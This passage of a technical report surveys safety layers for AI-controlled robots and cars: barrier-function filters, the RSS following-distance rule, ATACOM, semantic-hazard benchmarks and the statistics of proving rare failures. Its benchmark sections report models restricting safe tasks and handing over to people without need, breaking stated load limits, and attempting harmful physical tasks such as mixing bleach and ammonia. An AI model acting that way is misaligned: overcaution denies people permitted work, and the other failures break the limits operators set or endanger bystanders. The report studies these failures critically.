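At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet the condition. Suppose the policy proposes moving the gripper towards the shelf at 1 m/s and an angle of 45 degrees, which gives an approach speed and a sideways speed of 0.71 m/s each. If the limit on approach speed is 0.2 m/s, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

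Ames and colleagues state the central theorem. If every state has an available action that meets the condition, any controller that always chooses such an action, and whose choices vary smoothly enough with the state, keeps the system in the safe set. The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in a set exactly when h never falls at the set's edge.

The guarantee requires an available action that satisfies every constraint, and a robot between two trolleys closing in from both sides may have none. The delivery robot's 0.40 metres also assumed that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers another 0.6 metres while the robot reacts and brakes, so it needs 1 metre. A proof about moving obstacles therefore has to assume something about how they move.

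### A safe distance between cars

Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), make such assumptions explicit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out RSS, which aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim to prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it, and the only way to avoid being surrounded is not to drive.

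One of its rules says how far a car must stay behind the car in front. The minimum distance, or zero if the result is negative, is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car will then brake at b₁ or harder, and the front car will brake no harder than b₂. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers as it stops.

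Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software library for RSS, suggests ρ = 1 second, a = 3.5 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². With both cars at 50 km/h, these values give

d = 13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41 metres

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption, with both cars at 50 km/h | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 41 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate before it responds | 26 m |
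| The front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 45 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 53 m |

A common rule of thumb in Germany gives a following distance of 25 metres at this speed. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the front car brakes that hard when the rear car has left 41 metres on the assumption that it would brake at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 20 km/h despite having kept the required distance.

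The proof that the rule works is by induction. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum distance is defined so that the cars cannot collide before then. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if all road users kept to the full set of rules and assumptions, there would be no accidents.

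The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never rolls backwards, but real drivers may break these assumptions. A very large b₂ would cover almost every car but make traffic impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values. Traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications affect that choice, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules.

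The sideways rules need similar compromises. Intel considers two 2-metre-wide cars in the middle of neighbouring 3-metre-wide lanes, so each has half a metre to its lane's edge. If the same limit applies to both cars' sideways acceleration and braking, the rule lets them pass each other only when that limit is below 0.1 m/s². A lane change would then take almost eight seconds. Intel therefore suggests 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking.

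### When the road breaks the assumptions

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the following-distance rule. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the project. They calculated the minimum distance between two cars at 90 km/h under different braking conditions. It was 40.5 metres with ordinary brakes on a good road, 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip, and 1.4 metres when the rear car had excellent grip and the front car braked poorly. A car that always kept the worst-case distance would stay too far back to be useful on a dry summer day.

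Koopman and his co-authors also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Suppose both cars are travelling at 90 km/h when the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² half a second later. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car closes in by about a metre before it has slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars collide if they started closer than that. They added a term for such cases. This kind of error is easier to correct in a formula than in a network, because anyone can check the algebra.

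The rear car can follow the rule perfectly and still crash for other reasons. A falling boulder can stop the front car faster than any brakes could. The front car can swerve and reveal a stationary one. A lorry can spill a load, such as slime eels, that makes the road slippery. The rear car's own brakes may overheat and fade.

Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry road or steep icy hill, and prove safety separately in each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has identified its domain correctly. For instance, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather should switch to the rules for ice before it detects any. Using separate domains allows shorter distances on dry roads, but safety then depends partly on perception and prediction, where data and learning can help.

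Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, show how RSS can be combined with learning. An AI-based planner proposes an action, and a checker tests whether it is safe and replaces it with the required response if it is not. The planner can be a network of any size because the proof concerns only the checker's rules.

### The ATACOM experiments

Tölle and colleagues, whose robot arm hit the table after safe demonstrations, wanted the same kind of guarantee for a robot foundation model. They added a layer called ATACOM, which researchers had originally developed for reinforcement learning. It requires two assumptions:

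1. The robot's state is available, along with a motion model of the form ṡ = f(s) + G(s)a. This means that the rate of change of the state s is a part that does not depend on the action a, plus a part proportional to a.
2. Each safety condition has the form g(x) ≤ 0, with a formula that is known and changes smoothly, so that the layer can calculate how any movement would affect it.

The first assumption is mild for a robot arm, because engineers know the lengths of its links and can measure its joint angles. The second is also mild for joint limits or the height of a table. It is much stronger for loose objects, whose positions the robot has to estimate.

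ATACOM gives each constraint an extra variable that represents the room left before the limit. The states that satisfy the resulting equations form a surface, called the constraint manifold. At each moment the layer works out which directions run along this surface and turns the policy's action into a movement in those directions. As the gripper nears the table, for example, the layer can shrink the downward part of a movement and keep the sideways part. The full calculation has three terms:

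safe action = drift correction + error correction + B(s) × policy's action

The drift correction compensates for changes that would happen whatever the policy did. The error correction is zero unless something, such as a knock, has pushed the robot past a limit, in which case it brings the robot back. The matrix B(s) reshapes the policy's outputs. A barrier-function filter searches for the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposed, whereas ATACOM changes how the policy's outputs map to movements, so that any output produces a permitted movement.

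The layer also runs faster than the policy. In the table-top tests, the policy π0 supplied 15 actions a second and ATACOM recalculated its corrections 60 times a second. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels more than 3 centimetres between policy actions but less than 1 centimetre between ATACOM's calculations.

For the table-top tests, the team placed a box around each obstacle. The layer kept the spheres representing the arm inside the workspace and outside the boxes. The arm's three tasks were to pick up fruit from a clear table, a tennis ball about 10 centimetres from a large cardboard box, and various objects among up to three obstacles.

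With the layer, all the arm's movements were safe. Without it, π0 frequently hit the table in the fruit task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two, even when it delivered the object. Average task success was similar with and without the layer. It rose in the fruit task, because hitting the table had spoiled the arm's grasp, and fell slightly in the other two, most clearly among the obstacles. Successful attempts took slightly longer on average:

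| Task | π0 alone | π0 with ATACOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 26 s | 24 s |
| Ball beside a box | 23 s | 30 s |
| Objects among obstacles | 22 s | 22 s |
| Average | 23 s | 25 s |

Tölle and colleagues drew the obstacle boxes by hand. A segmentation program then located the objects in the camera images, and depth measurements placed them in three dimensions. The test shows that the layer can enforce correct boxes with little loss of performance, but not that a robot could produce the boxes itself. The team expects that other programs could automate the drawing.

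### Air hockey

The same group tested a faster task with Octo, another robot foundation model. An arm had to hit a puck into a goal while keeping its mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, its wrist and elbow above set heights, and its joints within their limits. Octo learned from 500 safe demonstrations by a conventional planner that did not use ATACOM. The team ran copies of the policy saved at several points in training, each for 500 episodes in simulation, with and without the layer.

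No copy of the policy broke a limit when the layer was in place. The policy without the layer got better at scoring during training but kept breaking the limits heavily. Both versions scored about equally often, so the layer reduced performance little, if at all.

This clearly shows that a policy can improve at its task without becoming safe. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the team trained more on the same 500 demonstrations instead of adding new ones. More varied demonstrations might have reduced the violations. Tölle and colleagues argue that a policy would need to see unsafe behaviour to learn to distinguish it from safe behaviour. A simulator could provide unsafe examples, but someone would still have to define "unsafe".

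An earlier version of the work, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), reported that in tests on the physical robot, the unfiltered policy committed more violations as training went on and scored less often than the filtered policy. The later simulations did not reproduce the difference in scoring. The filtered policy stayed within its limits in both versions, so that result is better supported than any benefit to performance.

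Meeting the first assumption on the physical table took extra equipment. The policy had learned from simulated images, so the team tracked the real puck with motion capture, rebuilt the scene in the simulator and gave the policy the simulated picture. A household robot would have to work without this laboratory equipment.

### Safety layers that find their own obstacles

Several groups have tried to automate the step that Tölle's team did by hand. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a layer called AEGIS, which works in four steps:

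1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the camera image.
3. Depth cameras measure points on its surface, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains them.
4. A barrier-function filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper.

In a test of 1,600 simulated episodes, everyday objects were placed near the target or in the arm's path. Adding AEGIS to the policy π0.5 raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because the arm stopped knocking over objects that then blocked the target. On long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

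The filter can cause such failures by moving the arm into situations the policy has rarely seen, such as unusually high positions above the table. This is covariate shift again, caused here by the filter rather than the policy's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues want to add training data from these situations. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead guides the arm back towards its task after avoiding an obstacle, and reports fewer collisions and more completed tasks than AEGIS. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraint while the model is generating its actions. On the same set of tasks, this method avoided collisions in 82.8 per cent of episodes and completed 81.6 per cent.

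AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter with a fixed obstacle position on tasks where the obstacle moves. In one group of these tasks, the policy collided in 90.0 per cent of episodes without a filter and 90.5 per cent with the fixed one. That filter had started with the exact position, but it kept the arm away from the same place after the obstacle had moved. The paper's own filter updates the positions at every step, and it cut collisions to 30.5 per cent in the same tasks. It uses signals inside the policy that indicate which object the arm is heading for, and treats everything else as an obstacle.

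*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracked the obstacle by following small patches of the camera image. The three projects' results are not directly comparable because their tests and definitions of a collision differ, but each project's layer prevented more than half of the collisions in the tests below.

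| Layer and test | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all tasks | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| AEGIS, long tasks | 83.5% → 40.2% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Park and colleagues, long tasks with moving obstacles | 82.0% → 34.0% | 63.5% → 45.5% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, six kinds of hazard motion | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested their layer on a real arm, in 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 90 experiments. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

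### Why filtered robots still collide

Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter comes with a safety theorem, but about 30 per cent of episodes with the filter were still counted as collisions, partly because of how they scored them. They counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than a millimetre from where it should have been. In just over half of the filtered episodes they counted as collisions, the simulator recorded no contact between robot and obstacle. If only episodes with contact count, the filter reduced the collision rate from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent.

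Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors and to parts of the arm that AEGIS does not guard. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may misjudge its position. AEGIS also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray readings. If some of those points belong to a handle or spout, the ellipsoid leaves that part unprotected.

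Better perception alone would not prevent every collision, though. In one of the tests with moving obstacles, Agarwal and Raghunathan gave their filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The collision rate fell only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent, compared with 46.0 per cent without the filter. The remaining collisions could have several causes, since the filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, its motion model only approximates how the joints move, and its constraint does not include the obstacle's speed.

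The filter also needs a fallback for when no action satisfies its constraints. Agarwal and Raghunathan's version carries out the policy's original action and records the event, so it offers no protection at that moment. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop, which is a better default for a slow arm but does not help if the obstacle is moving towards the robot.

### The exact form of the guarantee

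The theorem behind AEGIS guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Agarwal and Raghunathan list further conditions: a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of the state, a safe starting position, and a permitted action at every moment. They state that their working system relaxes several of these conditions, so they treat its lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a proven one.

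The guarantees for barrier functions, RSS and ATACOM all have the same form:

**If the state estimate, the motion model and the constraint are right, then the robot will not violate the constraint.**

| Condition | What it includes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | Where the robot and everything relevant are, within the stated error | In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter guarded the wrong object |
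| Motion model | Delays, braking, and a permitted action in every state | A wet floor halves the robot's braking |
| Constraint | Every part to protect, and limits on how others move | The front car brakes at 12 m/s² when the rule assumes 8 |

This is a stronger claim than a developer can make about a learned policy alone, because it covers situations that nobody recorded or imagined, as long as the conditions hold. Even if a box on the floor is unlike any in the training data, the robot will stop in time if it measures the distance correctly.

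The guarantee applies only when its conditions hold, and only measurement can show how often they do. If they fail in one encounter in 10,000, violations can occur at up to the same rate. Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance that a run of bad sensor readings will cause an accident. When a network estimates the state, rare objects and strange lighting can cause errors in its estimates, just as they can cause errors in a policy's actions. More data can then make an explicit constraint more reliable by making its conditions hold more often.

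## Dangers that geometry cannot describe

A robot could meet every condition of these guarantees and still hurt someone. It could carry an uncut blueberry across a kitchen without hitting anything, stop at a safe distance and hand the blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. It could also leave a blanket on a space heater. Both examples come from Sinha and colleagues. This report calls such dangers *semantic hazards* because they depend on what things are and how people use them. No limit on positions or speeds would stop the robot from handing over a blueberry but still let it hand over a spoonful of yoghurt.

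The harm also tends to come later. A collision happens within seconds of a bad movement, but the blanket might catch fire an hour after the robot has left the room. A filter that checks distances 60 times a second would find nothing wrong.

### Listing the rules

Sinha and colleagues call it infeasible to list a rule for every semantic hazard. A home with 1,000 kinds of object has about 500,000 pairs of kinds, and someone would have to decide which pairs are dangerous together, as bleach and ammonia are. The list grows further if it has to cover who is present, such as an infant or a person with a nut allergy. Rare dangers can therefore be missing from written rules as well as from training data.

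Engineers can shorten the list by writing broader rules, such as "Keep things that burn away from things that are hot", which covers thousands of pairs. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Foundation models can now take rules as ordinary sentences, but the model still has to recognise that a blanket burns and that a particular metal box gets hot. Whether the robot follows the rules therefore depends on what the model has learned.

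*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could steer a small wheeled robot on household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95 per cent. At first the models would send the robot down stairs, but they began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them it had wheels. The researchers point out that nobody could list every such limitation for a more complex machine.

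The models also often failed to tell stairs from ramps. In one incident, a model did recognise the stairs and moved the robot closer to photograph them as a warning, but steered so imprecisely that the robot drove off the edge. A downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels when the floor disappears, like those in many robot vacuum cleaners, could have prevented the fall without recognising the stairs.

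Written rules can also cover the order of events, for instance by forbidding a robot to leave the kitchen while the hob is on. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) notes that software which blocks actions in this way catches explicit hazards but halts the task. Such software works poorly when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops midway through the task. If a tea towel slides against a lit burner while the robot is cooking, stopping the robot leaves the towel against the burner.

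### Hazards the robot does not detect

A distance rule protects only the people and objects that the robot detects, and trained networks do much of the detecting. The problem of rare cases therefore moves from the policy to perception. If a network misses someone in unusual clothing, for example, the rule does not protect that person.

One reply is that a distance rule requires only detecting an object, which may be easier than identifying it. A laser pulse reflects off a sofa or a refrigerator even if neither was in the training data. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 supports this view. The NTSB found that an Uber test car had detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The car was travelling at just over 40 mph, and hard braking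 from that speed takes about three seconds. A rule to slow down for any solid object in or approaching the lane would not have required classifying her correctly.

Tabletop experiments also give some support. In *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), a program that outlines objects in camera images made errors in fewer than 2 per cent of frames. By contrast, the AEGIS safety layer sometimes failed by naming the wrong obstacle. But the *TAIL-Safe* scenes contained only a few simple, well-separated objects, so the low error rate is weak evidence of how the program would perform in a cluttered kitchen.

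A robot that stops for everything it detects will stop even for a drifting plastic bag, and it has to recognise objects to know which ones it can safely ignore. Laser sensors can also miss solid things, such as clean glass. Other hazards don't register on the robot's sensors. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell that milk has gone off.

Even a simple rule to stop when a person comes close depends on learned detection. Google DeepMind designed its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models to follow such a rule, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this newer model halts a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids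 customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

### Rules that clash and robots that freeze

Explicit rules can also conflict. Suppose a person stands a metre out from the kerb, in a lane 3.5 metres wide with a solid line on its far side. A car 1.9 metres wide that must leave a metre of clearance has to cross the line by 40 centimetres to pass. If the clearance rule and the rule against crossing the line are both absolute, the car can only stop, and if it is already too close to stop, it has no permitted action.

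Engineers can resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. For example, a car's software can treat the minimum distance to people and oncoming traffic as absolute, but let the car cross the lane line by as little as necessary when nothing is coming. This works for a few physical limits but gets harder as rules are added, because ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict and 200 rules form nearly 20,000.

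A robot can also get stuck when its rules don't conflict. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the *freezing robot problem*. Suppose a robot assumes that a person might walk in any direction at 1.4 m/s. After two seconds the person could be anywhere in a circle 5.6 metres across, wider than a 4-metre corridor. A robot that must rule out every collision will find no safe path and stay where it is.

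Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each person's movements would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd, because there may be no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others make room for them. The robot should therefore predict its own path and other people's together, including how they will step aside for it. Recordings of crowds can help engineers estimate how readily people step aside. But the robot's safety then depends on their cooperation, and someone looking at a phone may not move.

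Another option is to allow contact but limit the harm it can do. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits on power and force. A light robot that can only nudge people could move through a crowd that would trap a robot forbidden to touch anyone. This would not work for a car, and the right force limit depends on what the robot is holding. A push that is harmless from a padded arm could cause serious injury if the arm is holding a knife.

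### Learning the boundary from data

When engineers cannot write a formula for the safe set, they can try to learn its boundary from examples. Ahmed and Begum did this for a robot arm with two tasks, picking up a particular sweet and putting an object in a bowl. Their method has four steps:

1. A program builds a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The trained policy attempts each task about 500 times in simulation, with objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres or turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40 per cent of these attempts fail.
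3. A small network gives each moment a score, h, which combines how well the camera can see the object, how familiar the view is and how good the grasp would be. It learns to give visibility less weight during the grasp, when the gripper hides the object anyway.
4. A second network learns to predict how low the score will fall later in the attempt.

Apart from a discount for later moments, the second network estimates

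Q(state, action) = lowest value of h from now until the end of the attempt

If the upcoming scores are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, Q is −0.1, the lowest of them, and the action counts as unsafe even though the current score is good. When Q is negative, the software adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest. If Q is still negative after ten steps, the robot halts.

The policy alone succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of attempts. With the learned boundary, it succeeded in all 200 simulated and all 50 real attempts at each task. The figures for the policy alone are not exact, since 25 per cent of 50 is not a whole number, but the improvement is too large for this to matter.

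Ahmed and Begum state that their method offers "empirical rather than formal guarantees". Unlike a filter built on a control barrier function, TAIL-Safe has no motion model, and Q is only an estimate fitted to a limited number of attempts. The researchers prevent Q from changing abruptly, which helps it give sensible values between examples, but the real risk can still change abruptly. Q rated 0.84 per cent of unsafe test cases as safe. The simulation predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed on the real robot. Q became unreliable when objects were further out of place than in the simulated attempts.

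Two alternatives in the same study did poorly for different reasons. One compared five versions of the policy and treated disagreement between them as a warning, but this predicted failure hardly better than chance because the versions tended to make the same mistake. The other was a more conventional learned barrier function. It detected unsafe states well, but its corrections worked only 6.9 per cent of the time. Its output was almost flat in the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of which way to move.

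"Safe" in TAIL-Safe means that the robot will complete its task. An arm that picks up a knife cleanly and offers it blade first could get a high score. Researchers could train the same kind of boundary on harmful outcomes instead, but they would have to simulate and label those outcomes, so someone would still need to think of dangers like the blanket and the heater. A learned boundary can capture conditions that nobody can write as a formula, but only for situations similar to its training data.

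### Tests of semantic safety

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well AI models recognise physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which bases scenarios on injury reports from US emergency departments. Given a written scenario and four possible injuries, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models were right only 74 per cent of the time about how a proposed action would affect the risk. Accuracy also fell on video, by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5.

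In another part of the test, the researchers told models about a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point out objects it could handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A model can therefore receive the right rule and still break it, which is a serious weakness of rules written as sentences.

Newer models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. All the images were computer-generated, and many tasks used the same image with a different instruction. For each task, the model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or taking precautions. In the sequences, it could also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the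 right response, identified the hazard and proposed a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1 per cent correct on single images and 61.5 per cent on sequences. When three human experts independently labelled a sample, their majority choice of response matched the reference in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 erred mostly on the side of caution. It approved only 4.6 per cent of the image tasks that needed a safety measure, but it restricted 49.2 per cent of the safe ones. Learned judgement can therefore also stop a robot from doing safe tasks. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified that a sequence needed precautions and why, it proposed inadequate handling 27.1 per cent of the time.

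Larger models generally do better, but not consistently. In the ASIMOV test of written scenarios, GPT-5 beat both of its smaller versions, but the smallest version, nano, beat the medium-sized mini. Cui and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with 2, 4 and 35 billion parameters:

| Result (images / sequences) | 2 billion | 4 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct decisions | 20.8% / 7.6% | 37.3% / 13.1% | 24.1% / 26.9% |
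| Tasks approved that needed a safety measure | 46.0% / 75.0% | 64.7% / 23.2% | 0.4% / 22.1% |
| Safe tasks restricted | 22.3% / 10.5% | 1.9% / 47.4% | 82.6% / 22.8% |

On sequences, larger models made more correct decisions. On images, the largest model approved almost no dangerous tasks but also restricted most of the safe ones. The mid-sized model scored higher, although it approved nearly two thirds of the tasks that needed a safety measure. A single accuracy score can therefore hide which kind of mistake a model makes.

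Targeted training can help more than making the model larger. After training on 40,000 safety examples, the 4-billion-parameter model got 52.2 per cent of image decisions right, more than twice the score of the 35-billion-parameter model without that training. But the trained model restricted 71.9 per cent of the safe tasks in sequences. It also handed over to a person in 55.6 per cent of cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1 per cent before training.

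A model that rejects harmful requests in a test may still attempt them when it controls a robot. In EmbodiSafety, GPT-6 Astra approved only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. In September 2026, Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 control of real robot arms and asked them directly for harmful actions, without trying to trick them. Four of the tasks were to put a screwdriver in a toaster, heat a can of compressed air on a burner, drop a power bank into water, and mix the contents of containers labelled bleach and ammonia. The two models attempted these four tasks in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

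The gap may arise because EmbodiSafety has the model choose among responses that include refusal, while Robocurve gave the models a task and the means to do it. A model may identify a hazard when asked about it, yet fail to check for hazards while acting.

A separate check during the task may help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new test of whether a reasoning model blocks unsafe commands to the robot and asks for human help when unsure. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, safe task completion rose by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people.

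### Dividing the work

A filter that enforces distances cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can recognize the danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two separate checks, one on the robot's plan and another on each motor command. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with semantic reasoning above a low-level collision-avoidance system.

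| Hazard | What suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a wall, pressing too hard, driving off an edge | Formula | The robot can measure the relevant quantity and act on it quickly |
| Serving peanuts to someone with a known allergy, mixing bleach and ammonia | Learned judgement | The danger depends on meaning, and there is usually time to think |
| Pointing a knife at someone | Both | A model identifies the blade and the person, and a formula limits the angle |
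| Serving milk that has gone off | Neither yet | The robot lacks the necessary sensor |
| A child suddenly reaching for a hot pan | Neither yet | The robot must understand the scene within a fraction of a second |

Combining a learned model with a geometric filter can turn some semantic hazards into geometric ones. For example, once the model has identified a heater and a blanket, the filter can keep them a metre apart. The filter can do this reliably, but only if the model identifies both objects correctly and in time. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatched timing between such layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would cause alone.

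Timing is the main difficulty with the child and the pan. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury shown in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, and only 56 per cent were within half a second of the moment people had chosen. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 75 centimetres in 0.75 seconds, which may be the whole distance to the pan.

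## What it takes to show that a system is safe enough

Someone has to decide when a finished robot is safe enough to use around people, however its developer divides dangers between learned judgement and formulas. A long record without accidents seems like the obvious evidence, and a short calculation shows how much it can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p at every attempt, and no attempt affects the next. It then completes n attempts in a row without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95 per cent confidence, a statistician finds the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

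(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A robot that makes 300 attempts without a failure probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

Generalist published videos of its robot model GEN-1 repeating tasks without human help. Counting each run as free of failures gives these bounds:

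| Task | Attempts in a row | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |

The runs with boxes, vacuum cleaners and phones are consistent with the 99 per cent success rate that Generalist reports, but they are too short to establish it by themselves.

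A run of successes is weaker evidence if someone selects it afterwards. A robot that spoils one T-shirt in 20 would fail about 250 times in 5,000 attempts, and about three of those failures would be followed by at least 86 successful folds in a row. Anyone who saw only one of those streaks would put the failure rate below 3.5 per cent, when it is 5 per cent. Generalist does not say how many other attempts its robots made. Attempts filmed in one session also share the same table, lighting and objects, so the bound applies only to those conditions.

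The rarer a failure has to be, the longer the record needed to show that it is that rare. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives one failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for using manipulation robots on a large scale. Showing that would take 30,000 items without a failure, about 17 times GEN-1's longest run. To show that a household robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, its maker would need 300,000 hours without an injury. Working day and night, one robot would take 34 years to reach that total, and 100 robots would take about four months.

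For aircraft, He and colleagues give a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could fly three billion hours to demonstrate this before an aircraft enters service, so aviation relies heavily on analysing the design and testing its parts.

### Miles without a death

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven.

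| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate takes far more miles because there must be enough failures to count. Estimating it to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover even 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

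Fleets have since become much larger, and Waymo's has passed 275 million driverless miles. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an article about Waymo's crashes there. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

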